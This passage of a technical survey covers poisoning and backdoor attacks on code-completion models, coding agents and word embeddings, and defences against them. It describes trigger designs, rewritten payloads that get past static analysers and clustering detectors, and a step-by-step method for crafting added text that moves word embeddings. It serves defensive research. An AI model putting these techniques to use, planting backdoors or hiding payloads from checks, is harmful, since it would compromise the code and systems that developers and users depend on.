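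These rates look as high as those from the 2021 experiment, but the attacks relied on a text trigger, such as a particular kind of comment in the code. A programmer who faced the same coding choice without writing something like the trigger would not necessarily get the unsafe suggestion. The experiment shows how few files can plant a backdoor, but it is weaker evidence about how many programmers would activate it.

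### Larger models and coding agents

*Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) avoided this limitation by using code formatting as the trigger. Many teams automatically format all their code in a fixed style, so their files contain the trigger without anyone inserting it. The main target was a version of Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion weights. On real code where input checking matters, the poisoned model wrote unsafe code for 90.9% of prompts in the trigger style and 5.8% of others, compared with 3.4% for the original model. On randomly chosen real code, the rate in the trigger style was 46.8%. An attack meant to produce unsafe database queries succeeded much less often, at 35.3% on relevant code and 1.0% on random code.

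This is model poisoning, since the attacker fine-tunes the model in two stages and publishes the result. Half of the examples in the second stage were poisoned. When Tran and colleagues mixed all their data together and trained the model once, which is closer to what a data poisoner could achieve, it behaved much like the original. The two-stage attack also reduced the share of problems the model solved on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, from 85.4% to 80.0% for the input-checking attack and to 73.8% for the database attack.

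A coding agent can run commands as well as suggest code, so a backdoor in one could do immediate damage. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) made agents issue a command of the attacker's choice when a trigger appeared in something they read, succeeding up to 96.2% of the time. Here too, the attacker controls the fine-tuning and publishes the weights. Fine-tuning on poisoned examples damaged the models' general coding ability, and the researchers needed a second stage of training to restore it. They conclude that coding agents take more effort to backdoor than ordinary chat models.

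*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) tested an attack that works through the feedback users give on a model's answers, so the attacker needs neither poisoned files nor control of training. When the poisoned model had to choose between a secure and an insecure piece of code, it preferred the insecure one 53% of the time. Choosing at random would give 50%, so the model no longer favoured the secure version, but the 53% doesn't measure how often it would write insecure code when asked for a program. Its general knowledge score barely changed.

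These experiments show that models with tens of billions of weights can hold a backdoor, but none shows that an outsider who only contributes files could plant a comparable one.

### A test protocol

A developer can run the test on a private copy of the training data. The payload can be harmless, such as a safe option that the model seldom suggests, but it should be about as common in ordinary code as the unsafe option the developer is worried about. Aghakhani and colleagues had the least success with a payload that appeared only seven times in 18,310 repositories, which they attribute to its rarity.

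1. **Train a clean model and a poisoned one with the same settings.** Give the clean model the unaltered versions of the poisoned files, so that the two differ only in the attacker's changes. Repeat both runs with different random starting points.
2. **Vary the number of poisoned files and the size of the clean set separately.** Also count the honest examples of the choice under attack.
3. **Write prompts from files that neither model has seen.** Cut each file just before the choice. With 40 prompts, a measured rate of 50% could easily mean anything from 35% to 65%. With 400, the range is about 45% to 55%.
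4. **Draw several answers for each prompt.** Use the same randomness setting as the real product. Aghakhani and colleagues drew 50 answers at each of three settings and reported the highest success rate, which suits a worst-case estimate but overstates what a typical user would see.
5. **Decide in advance which answers count as unsafe.** Counting only the attacker's exact payload gives a lower figure than counting every unsafe answer.
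6. **Test contexts where the payload should not appear.** Include other settings in the same library, unrelated code and, for a targeted attack, other people's repositories. Syros and colleagues call the share of clean inputs that produce the payload the false-trigger rate.
7. **Measure ordinary accuracy on code that runs.** Report it for the affected library as well as overall, since an average can hide a local fall.

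The clean model's results matter as much as the poisoned model's, because CodeGen responded to some prompts with one of the unsafe answers Aghakhani and colleagues were looking for even before any attack.

### One answer or at least one in ten

Some papers report the share of single answers that are unsafe, and others the share of prompts for which at least one of several answers is unsafe. If each answer has a probability $p$ of being unsafe, independently of the others, the chance of at least one unsafe answer in ten is

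$$1 - (1-p)^{10}$$

| Unsafe rate per answer | At least one unsafe answer in ten |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% |
| 5% | 40.1% |
| 10% | 65.1% |
| 30% | 97.2% |

An attack with a reported success rate of 40% may therefore have changed only one answer in twenty.

Nobody can reliably convert between the percentage of answers that are unsafe and the percentage of prompts that produce at least one unsafe answer, because answers to the same prompt tend to be alike. For example, 40 prompts might have an average unsafe rate of 5%. If every prompt has that same rate, about 40% of the prompts will produce at least one unsafe answer in ten. If two prompts always give an unsafe answer and the other 38 never do, only 5% will.

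The clean CodeGen model was closer to the second case. It made a particular unsafe choice on one of 40 prompts (2.5%) when it gave one answer per prompt, and on five (12.5%) when it gave ten. If the answers had been independent, the rate would have been about 22% with ten answers and 72% with 50, but it was still 12.5% with 50. A poisoned model that scored 12.5% with ten answers would therefore have been no worse than the clean one on that measure.

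The percentage of answers that are insecure suits an editor that shows a single suggestion. The chance that at least one of ten answers is insecure is more relevant to a tool that displays a list, or to a team that asks for the same kind of code many times and could be made vulnerable by one mistake. Publishing all the answers, grouped by prompt, would let readers calculate both.

### Whether programmers accept the suggestion

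A poisoned suggestion does harm only if a developer uses it. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh et al., 2023) reports a study in which 30 professional developers did three tasks. Ten had a poisoned completion tool, ten had a poisoned tool that wrote code from a description, and ten had no AI tool. The researchers didn't tell the developers that the tools were poisoned. The table shows how many wrote vulnerable code, whether or not it came from the tool.

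| Weakness | Completion tool | Code from a description | No AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECB mode | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 1 of 9 |
| Database query open to attack | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| System command open to attack | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

Developers accepted ECB far more readily when it came inside a finished piece of code. Expertise didn't reliably protect them, since all three people who accepted it from the completion tool worked mainly in cybersecurity. A comparison group is necessary because developers also write vulnerable code without AI tools. In the database task, nine out of ten wrote a vulnerable query without one, so the poison can't have made much difference there.

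The groups were small, and none had an unpoisoned AI tool, so the study can't separate the effect of the poison from the effect of relying on an assistant. It also predates agents that write and run code with little supervision. These experiments didn't measure whether unsafe code gets through automatic checks and a final review, which is what matters when nobody reads each line.

### Large current models

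The data poisoning experiments used models with at most a few billion weights, and most added the poison during a final round of fine-tuning. Schuster and colleagues poisoned the main training data, but that data came from only 2,800 repositories. A large current model learns from far more code, and its developer then trains it further to follow instructions and complete tasks. None of these studies measured whether an unsafe choice learned from a few public files would survive that later training.

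*Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (2026) argues that attacks on the training of hosted models are difficult in practice because outsiders usually can't reach the data or the training process. This is a strong objection to model poisoning but a weaker one to data poisoning, since an attacker can publish code without knowing exactly how a model developer will use it. Secrecy about training still makes it harder for the attacker to choose files that will pass the filters and to find out which ones did.

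The developer of such a model could still test it without repeating the main training run, by adding known poison to a late stage of training on a private copy. If the poison changed the copy's code suggestions, that would show that the late-stage data needs protection. A lack of change would be only weak evidence about poison that had been in the main training data from the start.

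## Screening training code for poison

A team that finds its model could learn an unsafe choice will want to remove poisoned files before the next training run. It would normally start with parsing and duplicate removal, which take the least compute, then use static analysis and review by a language model. It would search for outliers in a model's internal features last, because that requires a model already trained on the suspect data.

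### Parsing and duplicate removal

A parser checks that a file follows the grammar of its programming language. Discarding files that fail this check removes damaged files but very little poison, because a careful attacker will have run the same check. Poisoned files don't have to work, but Schuster and colleagues see no effective way for a defender to test whether they do, since code from a repository often depends on other files, libraries and inputs.

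Removing duplicates is more useful. In the main experiments in *TrojanPuzzle*, the 160 poisoned files for the simplest attack were ten files copied 16 times each. Aghakhani and colleagues removed duplicates from the clean data before adding the poison. Removing duplicates from the final mixture would have left only ten poisoned files, and the paper doesn't report how well the attack works with so few. An attacker can get around this defense by writing more distinct files, which Aghakhani and colleagues think might work better than copies.

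Repository size gives a weaker clue. The 800 or more files in Schuster and colleagues' attack came to about 180,000 lines, and only 1.5% of repositories were bigger than that. But those larger repositories supplied about 42% of the lines in the training data, so a team can't simply drop them. The attacker could also spread the files over several repositories.

A company worried about a targeted attack might look for training files that resemble its own code. Schuster and colleagues tried this with MOSS, a tool that measures similarity between programs. The poison resembled the target's files no more than randomly chosen files did, with an average of 42 matched lines for the poison and 46 for the random files. They expect better results from searching for the distinctive text that a targeted attack relies on, but each company or project that needs protection would need its own search.

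### Static analysis

Static analysis finds unsafe patterns in code without running it. Semgrep, a widely used tool, matches patterns directly in the source text, so it can handle short fragments. CodeQL, another common tool, usually needs more information about the whole program.

A static analysis rule written for the right pattern can work very well. An existing Semgrep rule for one unsafe call caught every poisoned file in the simplest attack that Aghakhani and colleagues tested. But CodeQL missed 53% of the poisoned files when Gao and colleagues tried it on the same kind of attack with the same unsafe call. A good result with one tool and rule doesn't show that static analysis in general will catch an attack.

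Code that looks unsafe is also common and often harmless. Aghakhani and colleagues treat one function that sends a file to a website's visitor as an unsafe payload. It is dangerous if the visitor can choose the filename, but not if the programmer has fixed it. The function appeared 504 times in their 18,310 repositories. In two-fifths of those repositories, the safer alternative appeared in only 88 files, so the unsafe function may well be more common.

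Misleading names can also cause a simple rule to flag code wrongly. Schuster and colleagues point out that `PROTOCOL_SSLv23`, the most common SSL setting in their Python data, excludes the old versions 2 and 3. A text search for "SSLv2" would still flag every use of it.

A team can tolerate false alarms from a rule that is narrow enough to flag few files. Deleting every file that contains the file-sending function would remove less than 0.1% of Aghakhani and colleagues' 614,901 files, although the model would then have no examples of the function's legitimate uses to learn from. Broad sets of rules are harder to use this way. In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, Improta (2025) ran Semgrep with rules for many kinds of weakness and found that it missed poisoned examples and flagged clean ones.

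Static analysers typically ignore comments because computers don't execute them, but a language model learns from comments as well as code. Aghakhani and colleagues found that payloads outside executable code worked about as often (41.25% of the time) as payloads within it (41.88%). A plain text search covers the whole file, but the defender has to know what to search for. In 2024, Yan and colleagues used an attack called CodeBreaker to show that rewritten payloads could escape analysers.

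Some payloads aren't security weaknesses. Aghakhani and colleagues give the example of a cloud company that poisons a model to recommend its own libraries over a rival's. Security rules would not flag the poisoned files used in such an attack.

### Review by a language model

A language model can process a whole file, so it might detect a choice that makes no sense in context. Gao and colleagues tested this while evaluating CodeTracer, their method for tracing a bad completion to its source. They tested it on their eight attacks on one unsafe call, most of which used 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones. The table shows the share of poisoned files that CodeQL and a language model detected.

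| Kind of attack | CodeQL | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Payload outside executable code (2 attacks) | 0% | 11–17% |
| Rewritten payload (3 attacks) | 0–17% | 15–36% |
| Other attacks (3) | 44–53% | 23–38% |

The language model caught some poison in every attack, including four in which CodeQL caught none, but it never caught more than 38%. Gao and colleagues don't report false positive rates for these defences. If the language model wrongly flagged 1% of clean files, a team would have to check those 800 files to find at most eight of the 20 poisoned ones.

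Human reviewers may do no better. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study in which people recognised only 4.45% of poisoned examples. Reviewers struggle mainly because they don't know what to look for. Language models do much better when they can compare files with a known bad completion, but by then the poisoned model is already in use.

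### Activation clustering

The remaining checks examine how a trained model represents each file. Activation clustering assumes that the model processes poisoned files differently from clean ones:

1. Train the model on all the data, including any poison.
2. Run each file through the model and record the activations, the numbers that its last hidden layer computes.
3. Compress the activations to a few numbers per file. Schuster and colleagues used ten.
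4. Sort the files into two groups with K-means. This algorithm picks two centres, assigns each file to the nearer one, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats until the groups settle.
5. Treat one of the groups as poisoned.

K-means produces two groups even if there is no poison. If the biggest difference in the data is between, say, web applications and scientific code, K-means could split the clean files roughly in half, and the method would then flag one half.

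### Spectral signatures

The spectral signature method scores each file separately. It uses the same mathematics as the principal component analysis used to find fake accounts:

1. Train the model and record each file's features $R(x_j)$, as before.
2. Subtract the average $\bar R$ from each file's features.
3. Find the direction $v$ along which the results vary most.
4. Score each file by how far it lies from the average along that direction: $\tau_j = \big((R(x_j) - \bar R)\cdot v\big)^2$.
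5. Remove the files with the highest scores.

The original version, designed for images, does this separately for each label. The defender must first estimate how many examples could be poisoned, and the method then removes 1.5 times that number.

The method depends on poison having a strong influence on the direction $v$. Suppose a share $\epsilon$ of the files is poisoned, and that the average poisoned file is a distance $\Delta$ from the average clean one. If the files within each group have a variance of 1 along the line between those averages, the total variance along it is

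$$1 + \epsilon(1-\epsilon)\Delta^2$$

Suppose ordinary differences between files produce a variance of 9 in some other direction. The method will then find the poison's direction only if $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)\Delta^2$ is greater than 8.

| Share of files that are poisoned | Distance needed ($\Delta$) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 0.8% | 32 |
| 0.025% (20 files in 80,000) | 179 |

When only a few files are poisoned, they have to be extremely unusual to stand out. A defender can make them easier to detect by looking along several directions instead of one. In *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (2020), using a single direction failed on code, but using several found almost all the poison.

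### The test by Schuster and colleagues

Schuster and colleagues tested activation clustering and the single-direction spectral method on their own attacks. They gave the defender an unrealistic advantage by providing examples from the attacker's poisoned files to help decide which group or scores to treat as suspicious. Each cell in the table gives recall followed by the false positive rate.

| Model and unsafe choice | Activation clustering | Spectral signature |
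|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ECB, all files | 86.0% / 81.0% | 80.0% / 83.2% |
| GPT-2, old SSL version, all files | 75.0% / 45.0% | 43.0% / 48.8% |
| GPT-2, ECB, targeted | 92.3% / 41.2% | 82.7% / 89.8% |
| GPT-2, old SSL version, targeted | 73.0% / 42.9% | 57.0% / 57.2% |
| Pythia, ECB, all files | 100% / 87.5% | 39.0% / 54.8% |
| Pythia, old SSL version, all files | 100% / 33.6% | 98.0% / 20.5% |
| Pythia, ECB, targeted | 100% / 54.9% | 42.3% / 50.1% |
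| Pythia, old SSL version, targeted | 99.7% / 44.5% | 100% / 17.8% |

A detector that flags files at random has, on average, a recall equal to its false positive rate. By this measure, the spectral method did no better than chance in six of the eight tests, and it worked well only for the SSL attacks on Pythia. Activation clustering beat chance in every test but flagged at least a third of the clean files.

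### What a flag is worth

If a share $\pi$ of the files is poisoned, and the detector has recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose 800 of 100,000 files are poisoned. The first row of the table uses the rates for activation clustering on the untargeted SSL attack against GPT-2. The second uses the spectral method's best result, and the third shows how low the false positive rate would need to be for about half of the flagged files to be poisoned.

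| Recall | False positive rate | Poisoned files flagged | Clean files flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 45% | 600 | 44,640 | 1.3% |
| 100% | 17.8% | 800 | 17,658 | 4.3% |
| 75% | 0.6% | 600 | 595 | 50% |

A team that used the first detector and deleted every flagged file would lose 45% of its clean data and still have 200 poisoned files, ten times as many as Gao and colleagues used for most of their backdoors. Deleting that many files would probably do more damage than the attack.

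Smaller attacks make the problem worse. With 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones, a detector with 75% recall finds 15. For half of its flags to be right, it could wrongly flag only 15 clean files, a false positive rate of about 0.02%.

### Better settings and harder attacks

Le and colleagues thought spectral signatures might work better with different settings, so they tested 28 combinations against nine attack scenarios on models that write English summaries of code. In two-thirds of the scenarios, the usual settings were not the best, and the best ones lowered the attack success rate by a further 42 percentage points on average. In one scenario with 5% of the training data poisoned, the attack still worked every time after screening with the usual settings, but only 4.29% of the time with better ones.

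This shows that earlier tests underestimated the method, but a real defender couldn't easily repeat the result. No combination was best against every attack, and the researchers found the best ones by retraining models on attacks they already knew. They also removed 10% or 15% of the data each time, so when only 1% was poisoned, at least nine-tenths of what they removed was clean.

Le and colleagues also found that recall poorly predicted the attack success rate after screening. A few surviving files may be enough to plant a backdoor, which would explain this result. A team that compares detectors should therefore count the poisoned files each detector catches, and also retrain on the screened data and measure how often the payload appears.

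When Gao and colleagues clustered a model's internal features, the results were no more encouraging. K-means caught 9% to 33% of the poisoned files, depending on the attack. Spectral clustering, a different method from spectral signatures, caught 9% to 45%.

Outlier detection is particularly hard for code because programmers can write the same function in many ways. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025) explains that a detector may be unable to tell a harmless variation from a trigger, and that a pattern may be suspicious in one context and legitimate in another.

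The trigger can also be an ordinary context, with no odd word or symbol to find. Improta tested activation clustering and spectral signatures against the attack of Cotroneo and colleagues, which needs no trigger phrase. Neither method could separate the poisoned examples from the clean ones on any of three models. Tran and colleagues used an equally ordinary trigger, a coding style.

### Testing the trained model instead

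A team can also look for signs of poison in a model's behaviour. *MT4DP* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this for code search, in which a model ranks existing code by how well it matches an English query. The attack makes the model rank vulnerable code higher when the query contains a particular common word.

Nobody can tell from a single list of results whether the ranking is right. Chen and colleagues therefore used metamorphic testing, a technique that checks whether related inputs give consistent outputs:

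1. Choose a query that contains one of the ten most common words in all queries.
2. Make two new versions, one with a rare synonym in place of that word and one with a blank.
3. Rank the original query's top 50 results again for each version.
4. Flag the query if the rankings and similarity scores change more than average.

For example, a poisoned piece of code ranked 25th for "Get file from data dump". It fell to 34th when a synonym replaced "file" and to 36th when a blank replaced it.

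MT4DP was tested on 1,000 queries, 100 of which were poisoned. On average, 19.45% of the queries it flagged were poisoned, compared with the 10% expected from random flagging. Judging by the published figures, in a typical case it flagged about 57 of the 100 poisoned queries and 240 of the 900 clean ones. Its average F1 score was 27.3%, against 9.4% for the best earlier method. But flagging every query would give an F1 score of 18%, and MT4DP scored lower than that in 4 of 24 tests.

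The method is imprecise because changing a word also moves results in a clean model. In a pilot experiment, the change moved results by an average of 100.8 places in a poisoned model and 86.9 in a clean one.

Counting the flags for each word gave a much clearer result. When the attack used "file", the method flagged 63 of the 100 queries containing that word. The next highest count was 37, for "string". A team could use these counts to decide which word to investigate, provided the attacker chose one of the ten words tested.

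*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) presents CodeScan, which tests code completion models by looking for unsafe code that recurs across many of their answers, and evaluates it on 117 models. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, but has to name the kinds of weakness to look for and supply suitable prompts, so CodeScan would miss a payload that introduces any other kind of weakness.

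## Measuring how added text changes a word's meaning

A word embedding learns a word's meaning from the words that appear near it, so an attacker can change that meaning by adding text that places the word near new ones. The added text may contain no false or harmful statement, whereas a poisoned code file contains a payload that a scanner can search for if the payload is known.

In *Humpty Dumpty*, published a year before the code completion experiment, Schuster and colleagues measured how much added text it takes to change a word's meaning. They attacked embeddings that give each word one fixed list of numbers. Current language models adjust a word's representation to the sentence it appears in, so the results don't apply to them directly.

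### Appearing together and sharing contexts

Two words can be close in an embedding because they often appear together, as "polar" and "bear" do (first-order proximity), or because they appear near the same other words (second-order proximity). "Horrible" and "terrible" rarely appear side by side, since using both would be redundant, but they appear in the same kinds of sentence. In an embedding trained on Wikipedia, "terrible" was among the three nearest neighbours of "horrible", but it ranked only 3,675th among words by how strongly they co-occur with "horrible".

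The attack mainly targeted GloVe and word2vec, two widely used ways of training embeddings. Both start from co-occurrence counts in which nearer words are weighted more heavily. In GloVe, two adjacent words add 1 to the count, two words three places apart add 1/3, and words beyond a set distance add nothing.

GloVe learns two lists of numbers for each word, one for the word itself and one for its role as a neighbour of other words. It adds the two, so appearing near another word and sharing contexts with it affect the final embedding about equally. Word2vec keeps only the first list, which makes shared contexts matter more.

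### A formula for closeness

Raw counts mislead, because "the" appears near almost every word. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often two words appear together with how often they would do so by chance. The version linked to word2vec is

$$M_{uv} = \max\left\{\log\frac{C_{uv}\,Z}{k\,C_u\,C_v},\; 0\right\}$$

- $C_{uv}$ is the co-occurrence count of words $u$ and $v$.
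- $C_u$ and $C_v$ are each word's total co-occurrence count with all words.
- $Z$ is the sum of all the counts.
- $k$ is a word2vec setting, the number of random words that training contrasts with each real neighbour. Setting $k = 1$ gives ordinary positive PMI.
- The maximum replaces negative values with zero.

Suppose $Z$ is 1,000,000 and "pilot" has a total of 1,000. If "cockpit" has a total of 500, the pair would have a count of 0.5 by chance. A count of 20 is 40 times that, so with $k = 1$ the entry is $\log 40$, or 3.7. If "the" has a total of 50,000, its count with "pilot" would be 50 by chance. A count of 60 then produces an entry of only 0.2.

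The entries for one word form its row, $\vec M_u$, which describes the company it keeps. Schuster and colleagues combine both kinds of proximity in one measure:

$$\text{sim}_{1+2}(u,v) = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{f(C_{uv})}{\sqrt{f(C_u)\,f(C_v)}} + \frac{1}{2}\cos\big(\vec M_u, \vec M_v\big), \qquad f(c) = \max\{\log c - B_u - B_v,\, 0\}$$

The first half measures how much the words appear together. The corrections $B_u$ and $B_v$ reduce the weight of common words. GloVe learns them during training, and for word2vec they come from the PMI formula. The denominator keeps the fraction between 0 and 1, with a tiny positive number in place of any zero. The second half is the cosine of the angle between the two rows, which is 1 when the words have the same contexts in the same proportions and 0 when they share no contexts.

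For example, a target word's row might have weights of 3, 2 and 1 for the context words "network", "attack" and "office". A rare word might appear only near "office", with a weight of 4.

| | Row | Cosine with the target |
|---|---|---|
| Target word | (3, 2, 1) | – |
| Rare word before the attack | (0, 0, 4) | 0.27 |
| Rare word after the attack | (3, 2, 4) | 0.84 |

The attacker adds text in which the rare word appears near "network" and "attack". This text doesn't need to contain the target word, and the target's own row doesn't change. The combined measure rises from 0.13 to 0.42 through shared contexts alone.

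The same additions have less effect on a word that already appears in many contexts. If the rare word also had ten other contexts, each with a weight of 3 and none shared with the target, the cosine would rise only from 0.10 to 0.42.

On 250,000 word pairs, the combined measure had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual closeness of GloVe embeddings, compared with 0.47 and 0.53 for its two parts. The correlation is moderate, and even a high one wouldn't prove that changing the counts changes the embedding, so the researchers had to test this by adding text and training again.

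### From a wanted distance to added text

This is the same two-level problem as in the image attacks. The formula stands in for the inner training, so the attacker can work backwards:

1. **Choose the wanted distance.** The attacker may want one word to become another's nearest neighbour, or to move closer to one group of words and away from another.
2. **Find the wanted counts.** Starting from no change, a search repeatedly increases whichever co-occurrence count brings the most progress for the least added text.
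3. **Produce the added text.** A second program turns the counts into short word sequences. Some contain just the two words, and others surround the word with the target's usual company.

The victim then trains on the enlarged corpus. Gradients, which guide most image attacks, are of little use in the second step because most entries in a word's row are zero and stay zero until the count passes a threshold, so a tiny change has no effect. On one powerful desktop computer, the search took an average of 3.5 minutes per pair of words, after about four hours of one-time preparation.

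The sequences have at most 11 words and are not grammatical, so the researchers also tested a filter for text with high perplexity.

### The benchmark of 100 word pairs

Schuster and colleagues drew 100 random pairs from the 100,000 most common words in the January 2018 English Wikipedia. For each pair, they tried to make the first word a close neighbour of the second. With a budget of 1,250, they could add at most 1,250 sequences, and no word could gain more than 1,250 appearances. SGNS and CBHS are two variants of word2vec.

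| Embedding | Budget | Median neighbour rank before | Median neighbour rank after | Pairs that reached the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, 100 numbers per word | 1,250 | 192,073 | 2 | 72 |
| GloVe, 300 numbers per word | 1,250 | – | 1 | 87 |
| SGNS | 1,250 | 182,550 | 37 | 35 |
| SGNS | 2,500 | 182,550 | 10 | 49 |
| CBHS | 1,250 | 219,691 | 204 | 25 |
| CBHS | 2,500 | 219,691 | 26 | 35 |

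Without an attack, none of the pairs reached the top ten, so the added text caused the change. The median can still give the wrong impression of how often an attack would be useful. Moving from 219,691st to 204th in a vocabulary of 400,000 is a large shift, but a search tool that returns the ten nearest neighbours would still leave out the 204th.

The difference between GloVe and word2vec is consistent with how they treat the two kinds of proximity. Text that only put the two words together got 61 pairs into the top ten on GloVe but 7 on word2vec's SGNS.

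The theory predicts less well which formula an attacker should use, because the formula that best describes an embedding is not necessarily the best one for changing it. SGNS should approximate PMI, and the PMI version of the shared-context measure had the highest correlation with SGNS embeddings, 0.47. But attacks based on that version got only 15 pairs into the top ten, while attacks based on the version with GloVe's corrections got 35, even though its correlation was only 0.29.

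Anyone who repeats this test should train several clean embeddings, because neighbour ranks vary between training runs. Very rare words also sometimes appear as close neighbours by chance. It helps to record the cosine as well as the rank, because many words can have similar cosines.

### What the attacker has to know

An attacker who doesn't have the victim's whole corpus can compute the counts on a sample and scale them up. The table compares attacks that used a random 10% of Wikipedia's articles with the full-corpus attack, all with a budget of 1,250.

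| Attacker's data | Attacker's embedding | Victim's embedding | Median rank after | Pairs that reached the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Wikipedia | GloVe | GloVe | 2 | 72 |
| 10% sample | GloVe | GloVe | 2 | 79 |
| 10% sample | GloVe, different settings | GloVe | 2 | 75 |
| 10% sample | SGNS | GloVe | 110 | 11 |
| 10% sample | GloVe | SGNS | 152 | 19 |

A tenth of the articles was enough, probably because a random sample preserves the proportions in which words appear together. The slightly higher score with less data could easily be chance. The attack also worked when the attacker had only Wikipedia but the victim trained on similar amounts of Wikipedia and Common Crawl text, with 68 pairs reaching the top ten.

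Guessing the wrong training method weakened the attack much more. With an SGNS surrogate, only 11 pairs reached the top ten on GloVe, compared with 57 for a GloVe surrogate that used the same shared-context measure. Schuster and colleagues still describe these attacks as transferring between methods, and the ranks did move a long way.

The experiments don't show whether a larger corpus would protect the victim, but the PMI formula suggests it would help for existing words and not for invented ones. Suppose the corpus grows tenfold with the same mix of text. For an invented word, $C_{uv}$ and $C_u$ come entirely from the attacker, so they stay the same, while $Z$ and $C_v$ grow tenfold and cancel out. The same amount of added text should therefore have the same effect, provided the word is still frequent enough to enter the vocabulary. An existing word's counts grow with the corpus, so the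 attacker needs about ten times as much text to outweigh them.

### Effects on search, name recognition and translation

Some search engines add related words to a query by looking up the neighbours of its words in an embedding. A job applicant could exploit this by putting an invented word in a résumé and poisoning the embedding so that the word becomes a neighbour of, say, "iOS".

Schuster and colleagues tested this with about 2,000 résumés, 700 job titles as queries, and embeddings trained on all of Wikipedia. With GloVe, the invented word became the nearest neighbour of 11 of the 18 target words, with an average of 211 added sequences in those cases. Aiming for a wider margin raised the number of successes to 17, with an average of 661 added sequences. With SGNS, the attack worked for only 7 of the 18 words.

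The next table gives the median position of the attacker's résumé in the results when the embedding attack had succeeded.

| Neighbours added per query word | Search for the target word alone | Search for the whole job title |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88th → 1st | 103rd → 6th |
| 3 | 103rd → 5th | 108th → 10th |
| 5 | 107th → 10th | 111th → 14th |

The search engine's scoring helps the attack because it gives rare words more weight, and an invented word that appears in only one résumé is as rare as possible. Adding more neighbours to the query weakens the effect, presumably because it brings in words that other résumés contain. All the test résumés already included the target word, so the experiment doesn't show how far an irrelevant résumé would rise.

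The second application was named-entity recognition, in which a model finds names in text and labels them as people, places, companies and so on. The researchers trained GloVe on about 45 million English tweets and tried to hide about 65 company names by moving them towards place names. They tested one recogniser that used only the word embedding and another that also used each word's letters and a context-dependent embedding.

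| Added text, relative to the name's own appearances | Embedding only: labelled company / place | With other features: labelled company / place |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 / 4 | 12 / 4 |
| Up to 1/40 | 4 / 5 | 12 / 4 |
| Up to 1/4 | 1 / 8 | 10 / 10 |
| Up to 1/2 | 1 / 22 | 6 / 19 |

Even the better recogniser found only 12 of the names before the attack, so hiding six of them halved the number it found. Increasing a name's appearances by a fortieth had almost no effect, which fits the formula's prediction that already common words are hard to move. Accuracy on the whole test set barely changed.

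The opposite attack makes a new company name easier to recognise. The researchers moved an invented name's embedding towards those of well-known companies, then substituted it for the embeddings of the real company names in the test. With 2,500 added sequences, the better recogniser labelled 25 of these names as companies instead of 7, and the other labelled 18 instead of none. With 250 sequences, they labelled 13 and 8, respectively. In a corpus of 45 million tweets, 2,500 sequences are less than 0.006%.

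The third application was word-for-word translation. Relations between words are similar across languages, so a program can learn from known translations how to line up an English embedding with a Spanish one. It then translates an English word by finding the nearest Spanish one. Schuster and colleagues placed invented English words next to 50 real ones and checked whether each invented word received the real word's translation.

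| Language | Real words translated correctly | Successful attacks, as a share of those |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 82% | 72% |
| German | 76% | 51% |
| Italian | 69% | 58% |

The attacker added only English text. The Spanish, German and Italian embeddings were clean, and so were the 5,000 known translations used to align them with English.

### Why one poisoned embedding reaches many systems

A team that builds a search engine or a name recogniser often has little labelled data of its own, so it starts from an embedding that someone else trained on a large public corpus. An attacker who poisons that corpus needs to assume only that the team's model treats words that are close in the embedding as related. The team could check all its own training examples and find no poison, because the poison is in a corpus it may never have seen.

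The experiments only partly support this. One poisoned set of tweets affected two name recognisers, and one poisoned English embedding affected translation into three languages. But search, name recognition and translation each had a separate attack and embedding, so nobody has measured how much damage a single attack would do across all three.

*Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (2025) examines how attackers could use public model rankings to get people to adopt tampered models, including text-embedding models. This is model poisoning, but a clean-looking embedding trained on poisoned data would reach users by the same route.

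### Models whose word vectors depend on context

A language model starts with a fixed vector for each token, then adjusts it layer by layer based on the surrounding text. "Apple" therefore has different representations in a recipe and in a phone review. An attacker trying to change the word's meaning everywhere would have to change its representation in many contexts.

Co-occurrence still matters in these models. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) traces how they arrange general and specific concepts back to the same kind of co-occurrence counts that GloVe and word2vec use. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) found that averages over the whole corpus explain much of how a word's average representation changes from layer to layer. These studies make it plausible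 that added text could shift a word's average representation. Neither tested an attack, and the surrounding words might still correct the meaning in a given sentence.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) reports that the arrangement of related concepts persists despite large changes to their co-occurrence counts, because many other words help to maintain it. Added text may therefore move one company's name much more easily than it rearranges a whole category, such as the months of the year.

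Graf and colleagues ran the most direct test, using planted comments about three pairs of rival companies (Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna). They scored each model by comparing the probabilities it gave to two answers that were identical except for swapped company names. The test questions were not in the poison, so a model had to learn a general preference to score highly. The table shows the increase in preference for the attacker's company, in percentage points, compared with a clean model of the same size. The last two columns are for models that also had instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer requests.

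| Poison as a share of training tokens | 65 million weights | 1.3 billion weights | 65 million, tuned | 1.3 billion, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | +3.0 | +11.2 | +1.8 | +2.3 |
| 0.01% | +9.5 | +18.7 | +5.5 | +3.3 |
| 0.1% | +18.6 | +19.0 | +7.4 | +2.6 |

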